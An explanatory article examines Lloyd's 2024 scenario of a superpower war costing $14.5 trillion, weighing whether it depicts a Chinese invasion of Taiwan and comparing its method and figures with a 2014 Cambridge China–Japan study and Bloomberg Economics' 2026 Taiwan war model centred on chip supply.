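# Lloyd's 2024 geopolitical conflict scenario and the cost of a war over Taiwan

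## What Lloyd's published, and whether it is about Taiwan

On 9 October 2024 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which a superpower invades a neighbouring economy and the war disrupts global trade. Lloyd's (2024) put the cost at $14.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $7.8 trillion for the mildest version of the war to $50 trillion for the worst. These figures measure how far global gross domestic product (GDP) would fall below its level without the war. Lloyd's names neither China nor Taiwan as a combatant, though readers often take the scenario to be about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also gives no figure for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, or for lost chip output.

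### The institutions and the series

Lloyd's is a marketplace in London where brokers bring their clients' risks to underwriters. The underwriters work for separate insuring units called syndicates, which numbered 77 at the end of 2022. Lloyd's explains in *How the market works* that members provide a syndicate's capital, a company called a managing agent runs it, and each syndicate sets its own appetite for risk. The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market. Futureset, the Lloyd's research programme, published the war scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a research group in the University of Cambridge's business school. The centre says in *About the Centre for Risk Studies* that its supporters come from the corporate and financial sectors.

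Lloyd's offers the war scenario as general information, does not guarantee its accuracy, and did not require any syndicate to act on it. It states in *Research methodology* that its work with Cambridge neither replaces nor informs the disaster scenarios that managing agents must run for the syndicates they manage.

The scenario is the fifth in a Lloyd's series on "systemic risk", which Lloyd's defines as a risk of low likelihood and high impact that strikes either a globally important enterprise or several sectors, societies or national economies. Lloyd's (2023) opened the series on 11 October 2023 with extreme weather that ruins staple crops and causes global food and water shortages, and estimated the cost at $5 trillion over five years. A week later, Lloyd's (2023) put the cost of a cyber attack on a major financial payments system at $3.5 trillion. Lloyd's (2024) added a long economic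 stagnation in January 2024, at $5.2 trillion, and an explosive volcanic eruption in May, at $1.6 trillion. After the conflict scenario, Lloyd's (2024) published a human pandemic scenario in December 2024, at $13.6 trillion, and Lloyd's (2025) ended the series in March 2025 with a solar storm, at $2.4 trillion. Lloyd's had originally announced nine scenarios but published seven.

War and pandemic therefore cost far more than the other scenarios. Their headline figures are close, as are their mildest cases ($7.8 trillion for war and $7.3 trillion for a pandemic). They differ mainly in the worst cases, which cost $50 trillion for war and $41.7 trillion for a pandemic.

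These figures estimate what a war would cost if it happened. They are not forecasts that it will happen, so the $14.5 trillion could be exactly right even if the war never comes. Lloyd's offers its scenarios to help people think about plausible futures, not to predict particular outcomes. It sometimes blurs this distinction, as when it writes in *Building global resilience against systemic risk* that the analyses "forecast" the impact and cost of the threats. The confusion is partly understandable, because Lloyd's also gives each severity level a probability of occurring within five years, which a pure what-if exercise would not need.

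### The war, stage by stage

*Charting a course through geopolitical conflict* divides the scenario into eight stages and gives a rough duration for each. The scenario begins with years of rising tension. After a regime change (Lloyd's does not say where), relations sour between a superpower and a neighbouring territory that controls access to critical shipping routes. Then, in a matter of days, the superpower invades. The invasion comes with an internet blackout, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, a physical blockade, and strikes on air and land defences. This disrupts electricity, transport and communications in the territory and begins to disrupt world trade.

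Over the following months, a second superpower backs the besieged territory, allies join each side, and the two superpowers impose sanctions on each other. Cargo ships start to avoid the routes around the territory, though nobody has closed them yet.

The next three stages of Lloyd's scenario lead to the closure of the shipping lane. The president of the invading state responds to the sanctions by threatening to shut the shipping lanes, which creates an unofficial war zone. Military exercises follow, and opposing coalition forces mass in the region to counter any attempt at closure. After some weeks, the invader's lawmakers take up a bill that would bar other states from the lane unless its navy gives permission. Major governments try to negotiate, but the invader treats the forces still near its borders as proof of bad faith and closes the lane.

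The flow of goods through the area stops. Foreign governments weigh diplomacy against force, and a military response closes the alternative routes as well. Shortages then spread through raw materials, grain, construction equipment and microchips, production slows or effectively stops, and prices rise in already strained economies. In the last stage, which runs from weeks to months, the standoff continues and violence breaks out between rival factions. Ports and power plants suffer, governments move to a war footing, financial markets suffer a shock, and civil unrest grows around the world.

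Lloyd's models this scenario at three levels of severity, from a regional war whose effects last one year to a wide war whose effects last more than three. The fighting takes place in the besieged territory at every level and spreads to surrounding areas in the harsher versions, but nobody attacks the soil of either superpower or any other major power.

Lloyd's attributes the economic damage mainly to wrecked infrastructure in the conflict region and to sanctions and unsafe shipping lanes, which would force world trade to reorganize. Chips appear late in the scenario, as one item in a list of goods that stop arriving.

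### The case for Taiwan

Those stages suggest Taiwan. The target lies beside a superpower, commands important sea routes and is vulnerable to blockade. Lloyd's never calls it an island, but the description fits one. A second superpower then comes to the target's aid. This matches Global Reinsurance's account of the real dispute, in which Xi Jinping has vowed to reunite with the island by diplomacy or force, and the United States is Taiwan's ally and protector.

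Lloyd's also distinguishes the scenario from the war in Ukraine, asking the reader to imagine a conflict among actors with larger global trade interests than those involved in Russia's invasion. *Counting the economic cost* states that the scenario assumes a conflict between two superpowers, the top level on a six-point scale of wars. Few countries besides the United States fit both descriptions, which suggests that the other superpower is China.

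*Counting the economic cost* also shows that the modellers had real countries in mind. To estimate losses, they set a threat level for each country, using academic expertise on which states would probably take part, directly or indirectly, given present alliances. The published description of the method does not name those states.

The regional results hint at a war over Taiwan. Greater China, which usually includes Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as the mainland, is the most exposed region, with a loss of $4.8 trillion, or about 33 per cent of the global total. In the cyber attack, stagnation and solar storm scenarios, its share is only between 15 and 19 per cent, and North America has the largest loss each time. The size of the Chinese economy therefore does not by itself explain the region's share in the war scenario. A war in which the invader and the invaded were both in Greater China would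 produce that pattern.

But China trades heavily with everyone, so a war that closed a major Asian sea lane would also hurt it badly, whoever started it. The regional figure also combines the mainland and Taiwan, so it cannot show whether the model treats Taiwan as the victim.

### The case against

The narrative mentions Taiwan once, when Lloyd's lists its semiconductors with Australian lithium and Gulf oil as examples of goods the world depends on. Nothing connects that mention to the invaded territory. Lloyd's also says that no single country dominates the chip supply chain from end to end, and it gives the 2011 floods in Thailand and the COVID-19 pandemic as examples of disruption. It leaves out the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, which would be an odd omission if the scenario were about Taiwan.

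The geography also doesn't support the view that the scenario is about Taiwan. Lloyd's *Geopolitical conflict* discusses several chokepoints where conflict could stop shipping, namely the Suez Canal, the Turkish Straits, and the straits of Malacca, Hormuz and Bab el-Mandeb, but not the Taiwan Strait. It mentions China in its discussion of Malacca, where China's heavy need for energy leaves it vulnerable if a competing nation blocks the route.

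Then there are the past wars that informed the story. Lloyd's lists six:

- China's capture of Tibet in 1950
- the border war between China and India in 1962
- the war between India and Pakistan in 1965
- the Falklands War of 1982
- Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014
- Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

The list gives reasons both to think the scenario is about Taiwan and to doubt it. In two of the six cases, the People's Republic took territory by force, and the Falklands War began with a landing on islands. But Russia also appears twice, and Lloyd's refers most often to the war in Ukraine. The blackout, the cyber attacks and the strikes on infrastructure in the invasion stage all resemble what Lloyd's says Russia has done there. Lloyd's page about the role of insurance also takes its wartime examples from Ukraine, including the cover that let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports.

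Lloyd's has modelled, at most, a war over Taiwan in which the fighting does not reach the home territory of China or the United States. A war that included Chinese missile strikes on Guam, which is American territory, would fall outside all three severity levels.

### An earlier Cambridge scenario that named names

Ten years earlier, a war scenario written for the same Cambridge Centre did name the combatants. In *China-Japan Geopolitical Conflict Scenario* (Bowman, Caccioli and colleagues, 2014), a dispute over islands in the East China Sea escalates into air strikes by China and Japan on each other's industry, while their allies stay out. Even in the standard version, with nine months of fighting, the world loses $17 trillion in output over five years.

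The older study is useful here because Bowman and colleagues explained how they picked their war. They first fixed a severity, a conflict of a size that the world might see with a chance of about one in a hundred in any year, and then looked for a war to serve as an example of that class. They considered the Middle East, a clash between Russia and an eastern European neighbour, and Korea, and chose China and Japan largely because the consequences would be so severe. They also stressed that such scenarios are what-if studies, not forecasts.

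Lloyd's has not said that it chose the 2024 war in the same way. But the later scenario seems to take the same approach one step further, describing a class of conflict without naming an example. That would explain why it combines elements from the Himalayas, the South Atlantic and the Black Sea but matches none of them.

### What the press made of it

Few of the first reports mentioned Taiwan as a possible battlefield. Cyprus Mail's *Geopolitical strife could cost global economy $14.5 trln over 5 years* (2024) discussed the scenario alongside the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which had already disrupted shipping in the Black Sea and the Red Sea. TradeWinds, which covers shipping, led with the $50 trillion worst case and wrote of a superpower invading "a neighbouring country". Insurance Journal described the scenario at length, sector by sector, without naming a combatant. City AM's *Global trade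 at risk* didn't name one either, and its headline presented the hypothetical scenario as something Lloyd's "forecasts".

The exception was The Maritime Executive, in *Lloyd's* (2024), which reasonably compared the scenario to both Russia's war in Ukraine and an imagined Chinese seizure of Taiwan. The article was less careful with the headline figure of $14.5 trillion, which it presented as the most likely loss. Lloyd's describes that figure as an average across the three severities, weighted by their probabilities, and such an average need not be the most likely outcome.

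It is reasonable to read the scenario as a war over Taiwan, and the modellers probably had something closer to that in mind than any other single war. The two superpowers, the blockade and China's outsized share of the losses are hard to explain otherwise. But this is an inference, because Lloyd's has not published its list of countries. A war over Taiwan fits the scenario, but Lloyd's did not name Taiwan, so citing $14.5 trillion as its estimate for such a war goes beyond what it published.

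## How the model turns a war into a loss of GDP

The $14.5 trillion figure is an average across three versions of the war, which Lloyd's calls major, severe and extreme. The versions differ in who fights and how long the effects last, and Lloyd's roughly compares each to a past war.

| Level | Who takes part | How long the effects last | Past war | Five-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Invader and invaded territory; other superpowers only supply military equipment | One year | Six Day War, 1967 | $7.8 trillion |
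| Severe | Major powers also send their own forces | More than a year | Gulf War, 1991 | Not stated |
| Extreme | Minor powers join as well | More than three years | Korean War, 1950–53 | $50 trillion |

Lloyd's places the fighting in the besieged territory at all three severity levels, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the two more severe levels, where the fighting spreads. Nobody attacks a major power's home territory, so the largest economies keep their factories, ports and power stations.

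The Six Day War is an odd reference for the scenario's major level, where the economic effects end within a year. The fighting in 1967 was over in a week, but the Suez Canal stayed closed until 1975. Much of the damage in the scenario comes from a closed sea lane, so the canal's long closure suggests a longer disruption than Lloyd's assumes at that level.

Lloyd's does not give the loss at the severe level in its press release or the text of its scenario pages, but the figure must lie between $7.8 trillion and $50 trillion. Lloyd's offers an interactive tool that breaks the losses down by level, and a data dashboard that requires an account.

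### From a war to lost output

The five-year loss is a shortfall against baseline GDP, the output expected without the war. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in *World Cities Risk 2015-2025* (2015), a methodology for an earlier Lloyd's project, defined it as a sum:

five-year loss = (B₁ − C₁) + (B₂ − C₂) + (B₃ − C₃) + (B₄ − C₄) + (B₅ − C₅)

B is baseline GDP in each year, and C is GDP in the same year after the catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical city would produce $100 billion a year without a war. If a war cut its output by $20 billion in the first year, $10 billion in the second and $5 billion in the third, and the city then recovered fully, its five-year loss would be $35 billion, or 7 per cent of its $500 billion baseline.

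To estimate such losses for the whole world, the modellers first counted the wars since 1947 at each level of Lloyd's six-point scale and turned the counts into annual probabilities. Lloyd's ranks wars on this scale by their length, casualties, and economic and social impact, and puts this scenario at the top.

The Lloyd's scenario combines expert judgement with data on military power to set each country's threat level. For countries far from the fighting, it uses import records from Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, to estimate how much each one depends on the closed shipping route.

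The next steps concern cities. The series covers 277 of them, in 107 countries. The quality of a city's buildings and critical infrastructure determines its vulnerability, and highly vulnerable cities suffer heavy damage. A city's socioeconomic resilience then determines how it recovers from the initial fall in GDP. Finally, the modellers added up the countries' losses into regional totals, and those into a global total. Lloyd's calls this an aggregating model, because a single war causes all the losses. For volcanic eruptions, Lloyd's modelled a separate event for each country or region, so those losses do not add up to the global figure.

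Lloyd's does not publish the equations or values behind these steps, but they probably resemble those of an older model. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies described a model of 279 cities in its *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2018 Methodology* (2018). That model used city GDP data from the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, and Lloyd's credits the same data service for its scenarios. The centre collaborated with Lloyd's on the index and launched it as the Lloyd's City Risk Index (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2018). The descriptions of the two models also match almost word for word in places. The 2024 model therefore seems to be based on the 2018 one, though Lloyd's has not said how much changed.

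In the 2018 model, each city had a vulnerability rating, which set the percentage by which its GDP first fell, and one of five resilience grades, which set how much of the gap it closed in each later year. War came at three levels:

- The city mobilises but nobody attacks it. Factories switch to military production, consumers and investors lose confidence, and the effects last one year.
- Occasional missiles or air raids hit the city, many people leave, and the effects last two years.
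- An enemy bombs the city's industry and military facilities systematically, and the effects last three years.

The durations resemble those in the 2024 scenario. But the 2024 levels describe who joins the war rather than what happens to each city, so the modellers also had to decide what each city suffers in each version, presumably using the country threat levels.

### The results

Lloyd's equates the $7.8 trillion loss with 1.2 per cent of global GDP over the five years and the $50 trillion loss with 7.6 per cent. The modelled war begins in 2023. At the major level, it ends within a year and the shock is brief. At the severe level, a two-year war has lasting effects. At the extreme level, a three-year war leaves the world economy below its baseline at the end of the five years.

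That cut-off understates the loss in the worst case, because the $50 trillion excludes any output lost from the sixth year onwards. The $7.8 trillion figure probably leaves out little.

Greater China loses $4.8 trillion and Europe could lose up to $3.4 trillion. If both figures are averages over the three levels, the two regions bear more than half of the global loss. The Caribbean is the least exposed region, at $20.8 billion. The $4.8 trillion must be what Greater China loses if the war happens. Lloyd's calls it an "expected loss", which its glossary defines as a loss multiplied by the probability of war, but the expected loss for the whole world is only $1.4 trillion.

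### What the published numbers imply

Lloyd's doesn't give the probability of the war or the weights used in its average, but its other figures limit the possible values of both. The calculations below are inferences from rounded numbers.

The expected loss is the five-year loss multiplied by the probability of war within five years. Dividing the expected loss of $1.4 trillion by the five-year loss of $14.5 trillion gives a probability of about 10 per cent. If the annual chance p is constant, then 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.10, and p is about 2 per cent. For its extreme weather scenario, a global food shock, Lloyd's gives a loss of $5 trillion and an expected loss of $711 billion, which implies a 14 per cent chance in five years. The modellers therefore treat a superpower war as somewhat less likely than a food shock, but not as a remote possibility.

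The average also limits how much weight the extreme case can carry. Suppose that the severe case had no weight at all, so that the average mixed only the $7.8 trillion and $50 trillion wars. The weight on the extreme war would then be:

(14.5 − 7.8) / (50 − 7.8) = 6.7 / 42.2 ≈ 16 per cent

The $14.5 trillion average is sensitive to a judgement about a very rare event. The extreme war has at most a 1.5 per cent chance of happening within five years, and less if any weight goes to a severe war that costs more than a major one. At 1.5 per cent, the extreme war would account for $7.9 trillion of the average. Halving its weight and giving the difference to the major war would cut the average to about $11 trillion.

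The percentages also imply a baseline. If $50 trillion is 7.6 per cent of five years' GDP, the baseline is about $660 trillion, or a little over $130 trillion a year. The pandemic scenario gives roughly the same baseline, since Insurance Business reported its worst case as $41.7 trillion, or 6.4 per cent.

This baseline is rather high. World GDP at market exchange rates was a little over $100 trillion in 2023, and with growth of 5 per cent a year in dollar terms, the average for 2023 to 2027 would be only about $117 trillion. The modellers may have used a later five-year window or different assumptions about prices. If the baseline is a tenth too high, the dollar losses are too, but the percentages are unaffected, so they are safer to compare with other studies.

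### Where the probabilities come from

In its press release, Lloyd's says only that the probabilities rest on "several risk factors". The only input it explains is the count of wars since 1947, which gives little evidence about the chance of a superpower war. An annual chance of 2 per cent would mean about one and a half such wars between 1947 and 2023. The closest candidate is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other, but it counts only if China was already a superpower in 1950. Even if it counts, one war in 77 years is statistically compatible with an annual chance anywhere from well under 0.1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

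The choice of starting year also affects the estimate. Lloyd's chose 1947, as the beginning of the "Long Peace" in Europe, which leaves out both world wars. Bowman and colleagues had faced the same choice in their China–Japan study. They reasoned that a one-in-a-hundred-year conflict would be a world war based on the past century, but a conflict with 100,000 to 250,000 deaths based on the period since 1990. They also noted that wars seem to begin at random intervals, so the long peace may be partly luck.

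The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies gave lower odds in slides for a 2015 briefing. It put the chance of a war between one superpower and another G20 country at 1 per cent a year, and of direct conflict among more than two superpowers at 0.1 per cent. The slides used a four-level scale, so these figures are only loosely comparable with the 2024 one. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could justify a higher figure, but Lloyd's does not say whether it made that adjustment.

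The scale also doesn't match the scenario well. Level 6 is a conflict between two superpowers, but at the major level the second superpower sends equipment and no troops. That resembles outside support for Ukraine, and the 2015 slides placed the Ukraine conflict at level 2 of 4, with a 10 per cent chance a year. The invaded territory in the Lloyd's scenario is a major economy, so a war over it should be rarer than that, but it may still be more common than a direct superpower war. If the modellers therefore underestimated the chance of the major case, correcting the error would lower the $14.5 trillion average, because the least costly war would get more weight, and raise the $1.4 trillion expected loss, because the overall chance of war would be higher.

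Lloyd's glossary adds to the confusion by defining probability as the chance of the scenario within five years but giving "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. With a five-year probability, the average annual loss would be a fifth of the $1.4 trillion expected loss, or $280 billion. Taken literally, the label would mean that the war had a 10 per cent chance every year, and the world should have seen seven or eight such wars since 1947. The five-year reading is much more plausible. The label may be left over from the 2018 model, in which the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies multiplied five-year losses by annual probabilities.

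### Weak points in the damage estimates

A city's buildings and infrastructure are a sensible measure of its vulnerability to bombing, but a poor measure of how much a city on another continent would suffer from missing imports and lost customers. The Comtrade data should capture some of that harm, but Lloyd's does not explain how the modellers combined the data with the measure of vulnerability, or how they got from 277 cities to whole countries. In 2015 the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that the 300 leading cities on its list produced only about half of world GDP.

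The modelling of recovery is another weak point. In the 2018 model, each city had a single resilience grade for every kind of threat, from floods to wars. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies acknowledged this as a shortcoming. A city that rebuilds quickly after an earthquake may still struggle to replace its main trading partner. The grade also rose with national spending on insurance, so well-insured places recovered faster by assumption. If the 2024 model kept that feature, its results are not evidence that insurance speeds recovery from war.

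The treatment of neutral countries is also unclear. Lloyd's suggests that they might make short-term gains by replacing producers caught up in the conflict. But the 2015 method capped each city's output at its baseline. If the modellers kept this cap, no country could gain from the war in the model, and the estimated global loss would be somewhat too high.

### Comparison with the China–Japan war

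The Cambridge Centre's 2014 study of a war between China and Japan is a useful check because it used a different method and disclosed far more of it. Bowman and colleagues used Oxford Economics' Global Economic Model, which represents 47 economies in detail and links them through trade, prices, interest rates and exchange rates. They applied most of the shocks to China and Japan, and a few to the world oil price and to share prices in the United States and neighbouring Asian countries. The model then calculated the remaining effects.

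For a nine-month war, they cut both countries' exports and imports by 40 per cent, destroyed 2 per cent of their capital stock and raised the world oil price by 20 per cent. For a five-year war, they cut trade by 80 per cent, destroyed 10 per cent of the capital and raised the oil price by 50 per cent. The resulting losses over five years, in trillions of dollars, were:

| | Nine-month war | Two-year war | Five-year war |
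|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Japan | 1.5 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| United States | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| European Union | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| World | 17.4 | 27.0 | 34.2 |

The loss from the longest war is $32 trillion in the study's summary, but $34.2 trillion in its detailed results and in the 2015 slides. In the nine-month war, the United States and the European Union together lose $5.0 trillion though they don't fight, close to the $5.9 trillion the combatants lose.

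The world economy in the older model was much smaller than in Lloyd's, at $55.7 trillion in the year before the war, so similar dollar losses are a larger share of output. Bowman and colleagues assumed baseline growth of 3.2 per cent a year, which gives a five-year baseline of about $306 trillion. The three wars cost roughly 5.7, 8.8 and 11.2 per cent of that baseline. Lloyd's range is 1.2 to 7.6 per cent, and its $14.5 trillion average is about 2.2 per cent. Relative to the size of the economy, a nine-month war between China and Japan costs almost five times as much as Lloyd's one-year war.

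Differences between the two scenarios explain part of the gap. In the older one, China and Japan bomb each other's industry, while in the Lloyd's scenario neither superpower is attacked at home. But the combatants' allies stay out of the older war, which should reduce the economic loss. Some of the gap probably comes from the method, because a model with explicit trade links can pass a shock from one economy to the next. Lloyd's has not published the shocks it applied, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the scenarios and how much from the method.

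The studies also differ on how much a longer war adds to the cost. In the 2014 study, the five-year war costs the world only twice as much as the nine-month one, whereas Lloyd's extreme war costs more than six times as much as its major one. Lloyd's extreme war involves more countries as well as lasting longer, which should widen the range. But Bowman and colleagues found that for China most of the damage came with the outbreak, because foreign customers found other suppliers and did not all come back. Japan's losses, however, almost tripled when the war lasted two years instead of nine months. If a war over a major trade route did most of its damage at the outbreak, as it did for China in that study, $7.8 trillion would be too low for even a short conflict.

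The older study's estimates are also uncertain. Bowman and colleagues warned that they were pushing a model built on normal economic behaviour "outside their comfort zone", and that errors compound from one stage to the next. They considered the relative severity of outcomes more informative than the precise totals.

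## Chip supply: what the scenario omits and other estimates include

Lloyd's expects a war to cause chip shortages and raise the prices of products that contain chips. In its narrative, it foresees "chronic shortages and delays" for makers of cars, technology and medical devices, about half of which contain chips. It also notes that Europe depends on other industrial countries for the chips in its cars and electronics, but does not say how much of Europe's loss would come from chip shortages.

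A war could disrupt manufacturing more severely than the Thai floods that Lloyd's cites as a precedent, because it could destroy factories or cut them off for years. After a flood, most manufacturers can clean up and restart once the water recedes.

An earlier Lloyd's report on semiconductors also made the point that no country dominates the chip supply chain from end to end. *Reliance on Semiconductors Makes Addressing Supply Chain Risk Critical* quotes the sentence, which adds that different countries lead different stages and rely on one another. This is true, but one country can still dominate a stage that all the others need. American companies design most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors, but Taiwan manufactures most of them.

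Lloyd's gives no figures for TSMC or lost chip output, and does not estimate how long it would take to replace lost factories. It is therefore unclear whether the model includes a chip shock. If it does, the shock is most likely captured in the trade data that the modellers used to measure each country's dependence on the closed shipping route. But lack of a chip worth a few dollars can delay production of a car worth tens of thousands, so the value of a country's chip imports would understate the damage unless the modellers adjusted for this.

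### Why Taiwan matters

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design processors but have no chip factories, or "fabs", and TSMC makes most of their advanced chips. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) put TSMC's share of world foundry revenue at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9 per cent, the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4 per cent and UMC, another Taiwanese company, 3.9 per cent.

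This share differs from the share of chips that a war would cut off. It leaves out the processors that Intel and Samsung make for their own products, and it includes TSMC's output abroad. It also measures revenue rather than the number of chips, and TSMC charges far more for advanced chips than its rivals do for older ones.

Estimates of Taiwan's share of production depend on which chips count as advanced. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

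- Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at over 90 per cent.
- Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024) gives Taiwan 92 per cent of logic chips at 10 nanometres and below.
- Evertiq reports a broader measure for 2023, in which Taiwan had 68 per cent of capacity at 16 nanometres and below.
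- Bloomberg Economics uses capacity data for 2024 and gives Taiwan 62 per cent of cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones.

The choice between these shares affects any estimate of a war's cost. If Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the processors in new phones and AI data centres, a model that removes only 62 per cent of them understates the shortage.

TSMC is building more capacity abroad, but slowly relative to its size. Chief executive C.C. Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company starts each new generation in Taiwan because production has to work closely with research. Its 2-nanometre chips, in volume production since late 2025, come from Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. Its first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and was still increasing output in July 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC's Arizona expansion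 moves past initial hurdles*. A second Arizona fab should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan should follow in 2028.

TrendForce's *TSMC's Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) cites analysts who expect overseas fabs to provide about a fifth of TSMC's total output, including older chips, by 2028. For chips below 5 nanometres, Taiwan's economics ministry expects Taiwan to produce 85 per cent and the United States 15 per cent in 2030, changing to 80 and 20 per cent by 2036. Those shares add up to 100 per cent without Samsung's fabs in South Korea, so they probably cover only TSMC's production.

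In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. But it is also expanding at home. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call, counts 13 advanced chip and packaging plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad.

On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Copying an existing process should take less time, because the development work is done. But TSMC's first Arizona fab, announced in 2020, still took about five years to reach production, and TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan were free to help, which they might not be after a war.

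If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the shortage could therefore last for most of the five-year period in the Lloyd's scenario. At the scenario's major level, the effects end after one year, so a war over Taiwan could fit that level only if the fabs survived and reopened quickly.

### Bloomberg's model of a war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics published a model in February 2026 that does name the combatants. China invades Taiwan, and the United States intervenes. The analysts thought a war of a few months plausible but calculated losses for a full year to keep the result comparable with their other studies. Like Lloyd's, they assumed that neither superpower strikes the other's homeland. They also ruled out nuclear weapons.

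The model has three channels: chips, trade and financial markets.

The analysts started with five manufacturing sectors that use chips directly: electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. Together they produce 5.3 per cent of the world's value added, or almost $6 trillion a year. The analysts assumed that a product cannot be made if a chip is missing, so output falls in line with chip supply. They then used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate the effect on suppliers. For example, if car factories slow down, steelmakers sell less.

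Losing Taiwan removes 62 per cent of cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. In the war case, China also stops exporting chips, which removes another 32 per cent of the world's capacity for older types. Export controls, disrupted shipping and the loss of Taiwanese materials and packaging make the shortage worse. Outside China, production falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics and by 65 per cent in the other chip-using sectors. China keeps its own chips but still faces a 30 per cent shortfall.

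Trade between the United States and China stops. American allies impose 50 per cent tariffs on China, which retaliates in proportion. Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity. The analysts traced the affected cargo with a shipping model that covers 1,380 ports. If an industry suffered both a chip shortage and a loss of exports, they counted only the larger of the two to avoid double counting.

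**Financial markets.** The analysts added a jump in the VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in American shares. The jump is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The war costs $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. The analysts also modelled a year-long air and sea blockade without a war, which costs 5.3 per cent. The first-year losses, as percentages of GDP, are:

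| Economy | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40 | 12.5 |
| South Korea | 23 | Not stated |
| Japan | 14.7 | Not stated |
| China | 11 | 8.9 |
| European Union | 10.9 | Not stated |
| India | 8 | Not stated |
| United States | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 6.1 | Not stated |
| World | 9.6 | 5.3 |

Taiwan's 40 per cent is an assumption the analysts based on other modern wars. The other figures in the war column come from the model.

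The blockade involves no fighting, milder tariffs and a smaller financial shock than the war, yet the world still loses more than half as much. Bloomberg Economics attributes most of that loss to chips. Output of advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent, and output in the other chip-using sectors by 30 per cent. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 points of South Korea's 23 per cent loss in the war case to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance.

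A blockade could also halt production at the fabs, because Taiwan imports most of its energy. In April 2026, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks of a full blockade. If the fabs shut down during the blockade, exports might take months to restart after it ends.

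### How far to trust the $10.6 trillion

The result depends heavily on the assumption that output falls one-for-one with chip supply, which could overstate or understate the loss. Companies would probably save scarce chips for their most valuable products, so the value of output might fall by less than the number of chips. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that stockpiles could also reduce the loss. But if Taiwan's chips are irreplaceable and most products need at least one, output would fall further. If all production in the chip-using sectors stopped, the war would cost more than 15 per cent of world GDP.

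Much of the loss also occurs outside those sectors. They produce 5.3 per cent of the world's value added, so even a 75 per cent cut everywhere would directly remove about 4 per cent of GDP. The rest of the 9.6 per cent comes from their suppliers, lost trade and the financial shock. These effects are harder to check than the number of missing chips.

Bloomberg's industry analysts, who contributed to the same report, give some reasons to think the model's cuts in output are too deep. They expect smartphone sales to fall by as much as 80 per cent, in line with the model, but PC market revenue to fall by only 30 to 40 per cent, because Intel supplies more than 70 per cent of PC processors and could fill part of the gap. Taiwan meets about 18 per cent of carmakers' chip needs, and losing that supply would put up to 1.9 million vehicles at risk at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen in 2026. That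 is roughly one in seven of the vehicles they sell, compared with a 65 per cent cut in the model. The comparison is not exact, since the model also removes Chinese chips and the PC estimate leaves out trade embargoes, but the model may exaggerate the damage to cars.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. The model leaves out China's exports of critical minerals and magnets, which Beijing would probably ban at once. It also may not capture how much share prices and investment now depend on AI. It uses a market shock the size of the one in 2022, which seems small for a war between the United States and China. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and Bloomberg Economics warns that losing Taiwan's fabs could cause a crash and a slump in investment beyond what the model implies.

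### Earlier estimates

The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reported Bloomberg's previous estimate, from January 2024. That estimate put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion, or 10.2 per cent of world GDP, and the cost of a blockade at 5 per cent. The world totals barely changed in the 2026 update, but China's estimated loss in a war fell from 16.7 to 11 per cent. The update accounts for the chips China would keep by halting its exports, which may explain part of the drop.

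In 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm, studied a hypothetical year-long blockade of Taiwan. Its conservative estimate, as reported by the Stimson Center, was that the industries most dependent on Taiwan's chips would lose about $1.6 trillion in revenue. This is much lower than Bloomberg's figure, mainly because it leaves out most of the knock-on damage to other industries. It also measures revenue, which, unlike GDP, includes the cost of parts and materials. Rhodium warned that crucial data on the chip supply chain are not public, which limits every estimate of this kind.

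### Lloyd's and Bloomberg on one scale

Lloyd's gives its losses as shares of five years' GDP, while Bloomberg uses a single year. Multiplying Lloyd's percentages by five puts them on Bloomberg's scale:

| Estimate | Period of the loss | Share of one year's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, major war | Five years | 6% |
| Lloyd's, weighted average | Five years | 11% |
| Lloyd's, extreme war | Five years | 38% |
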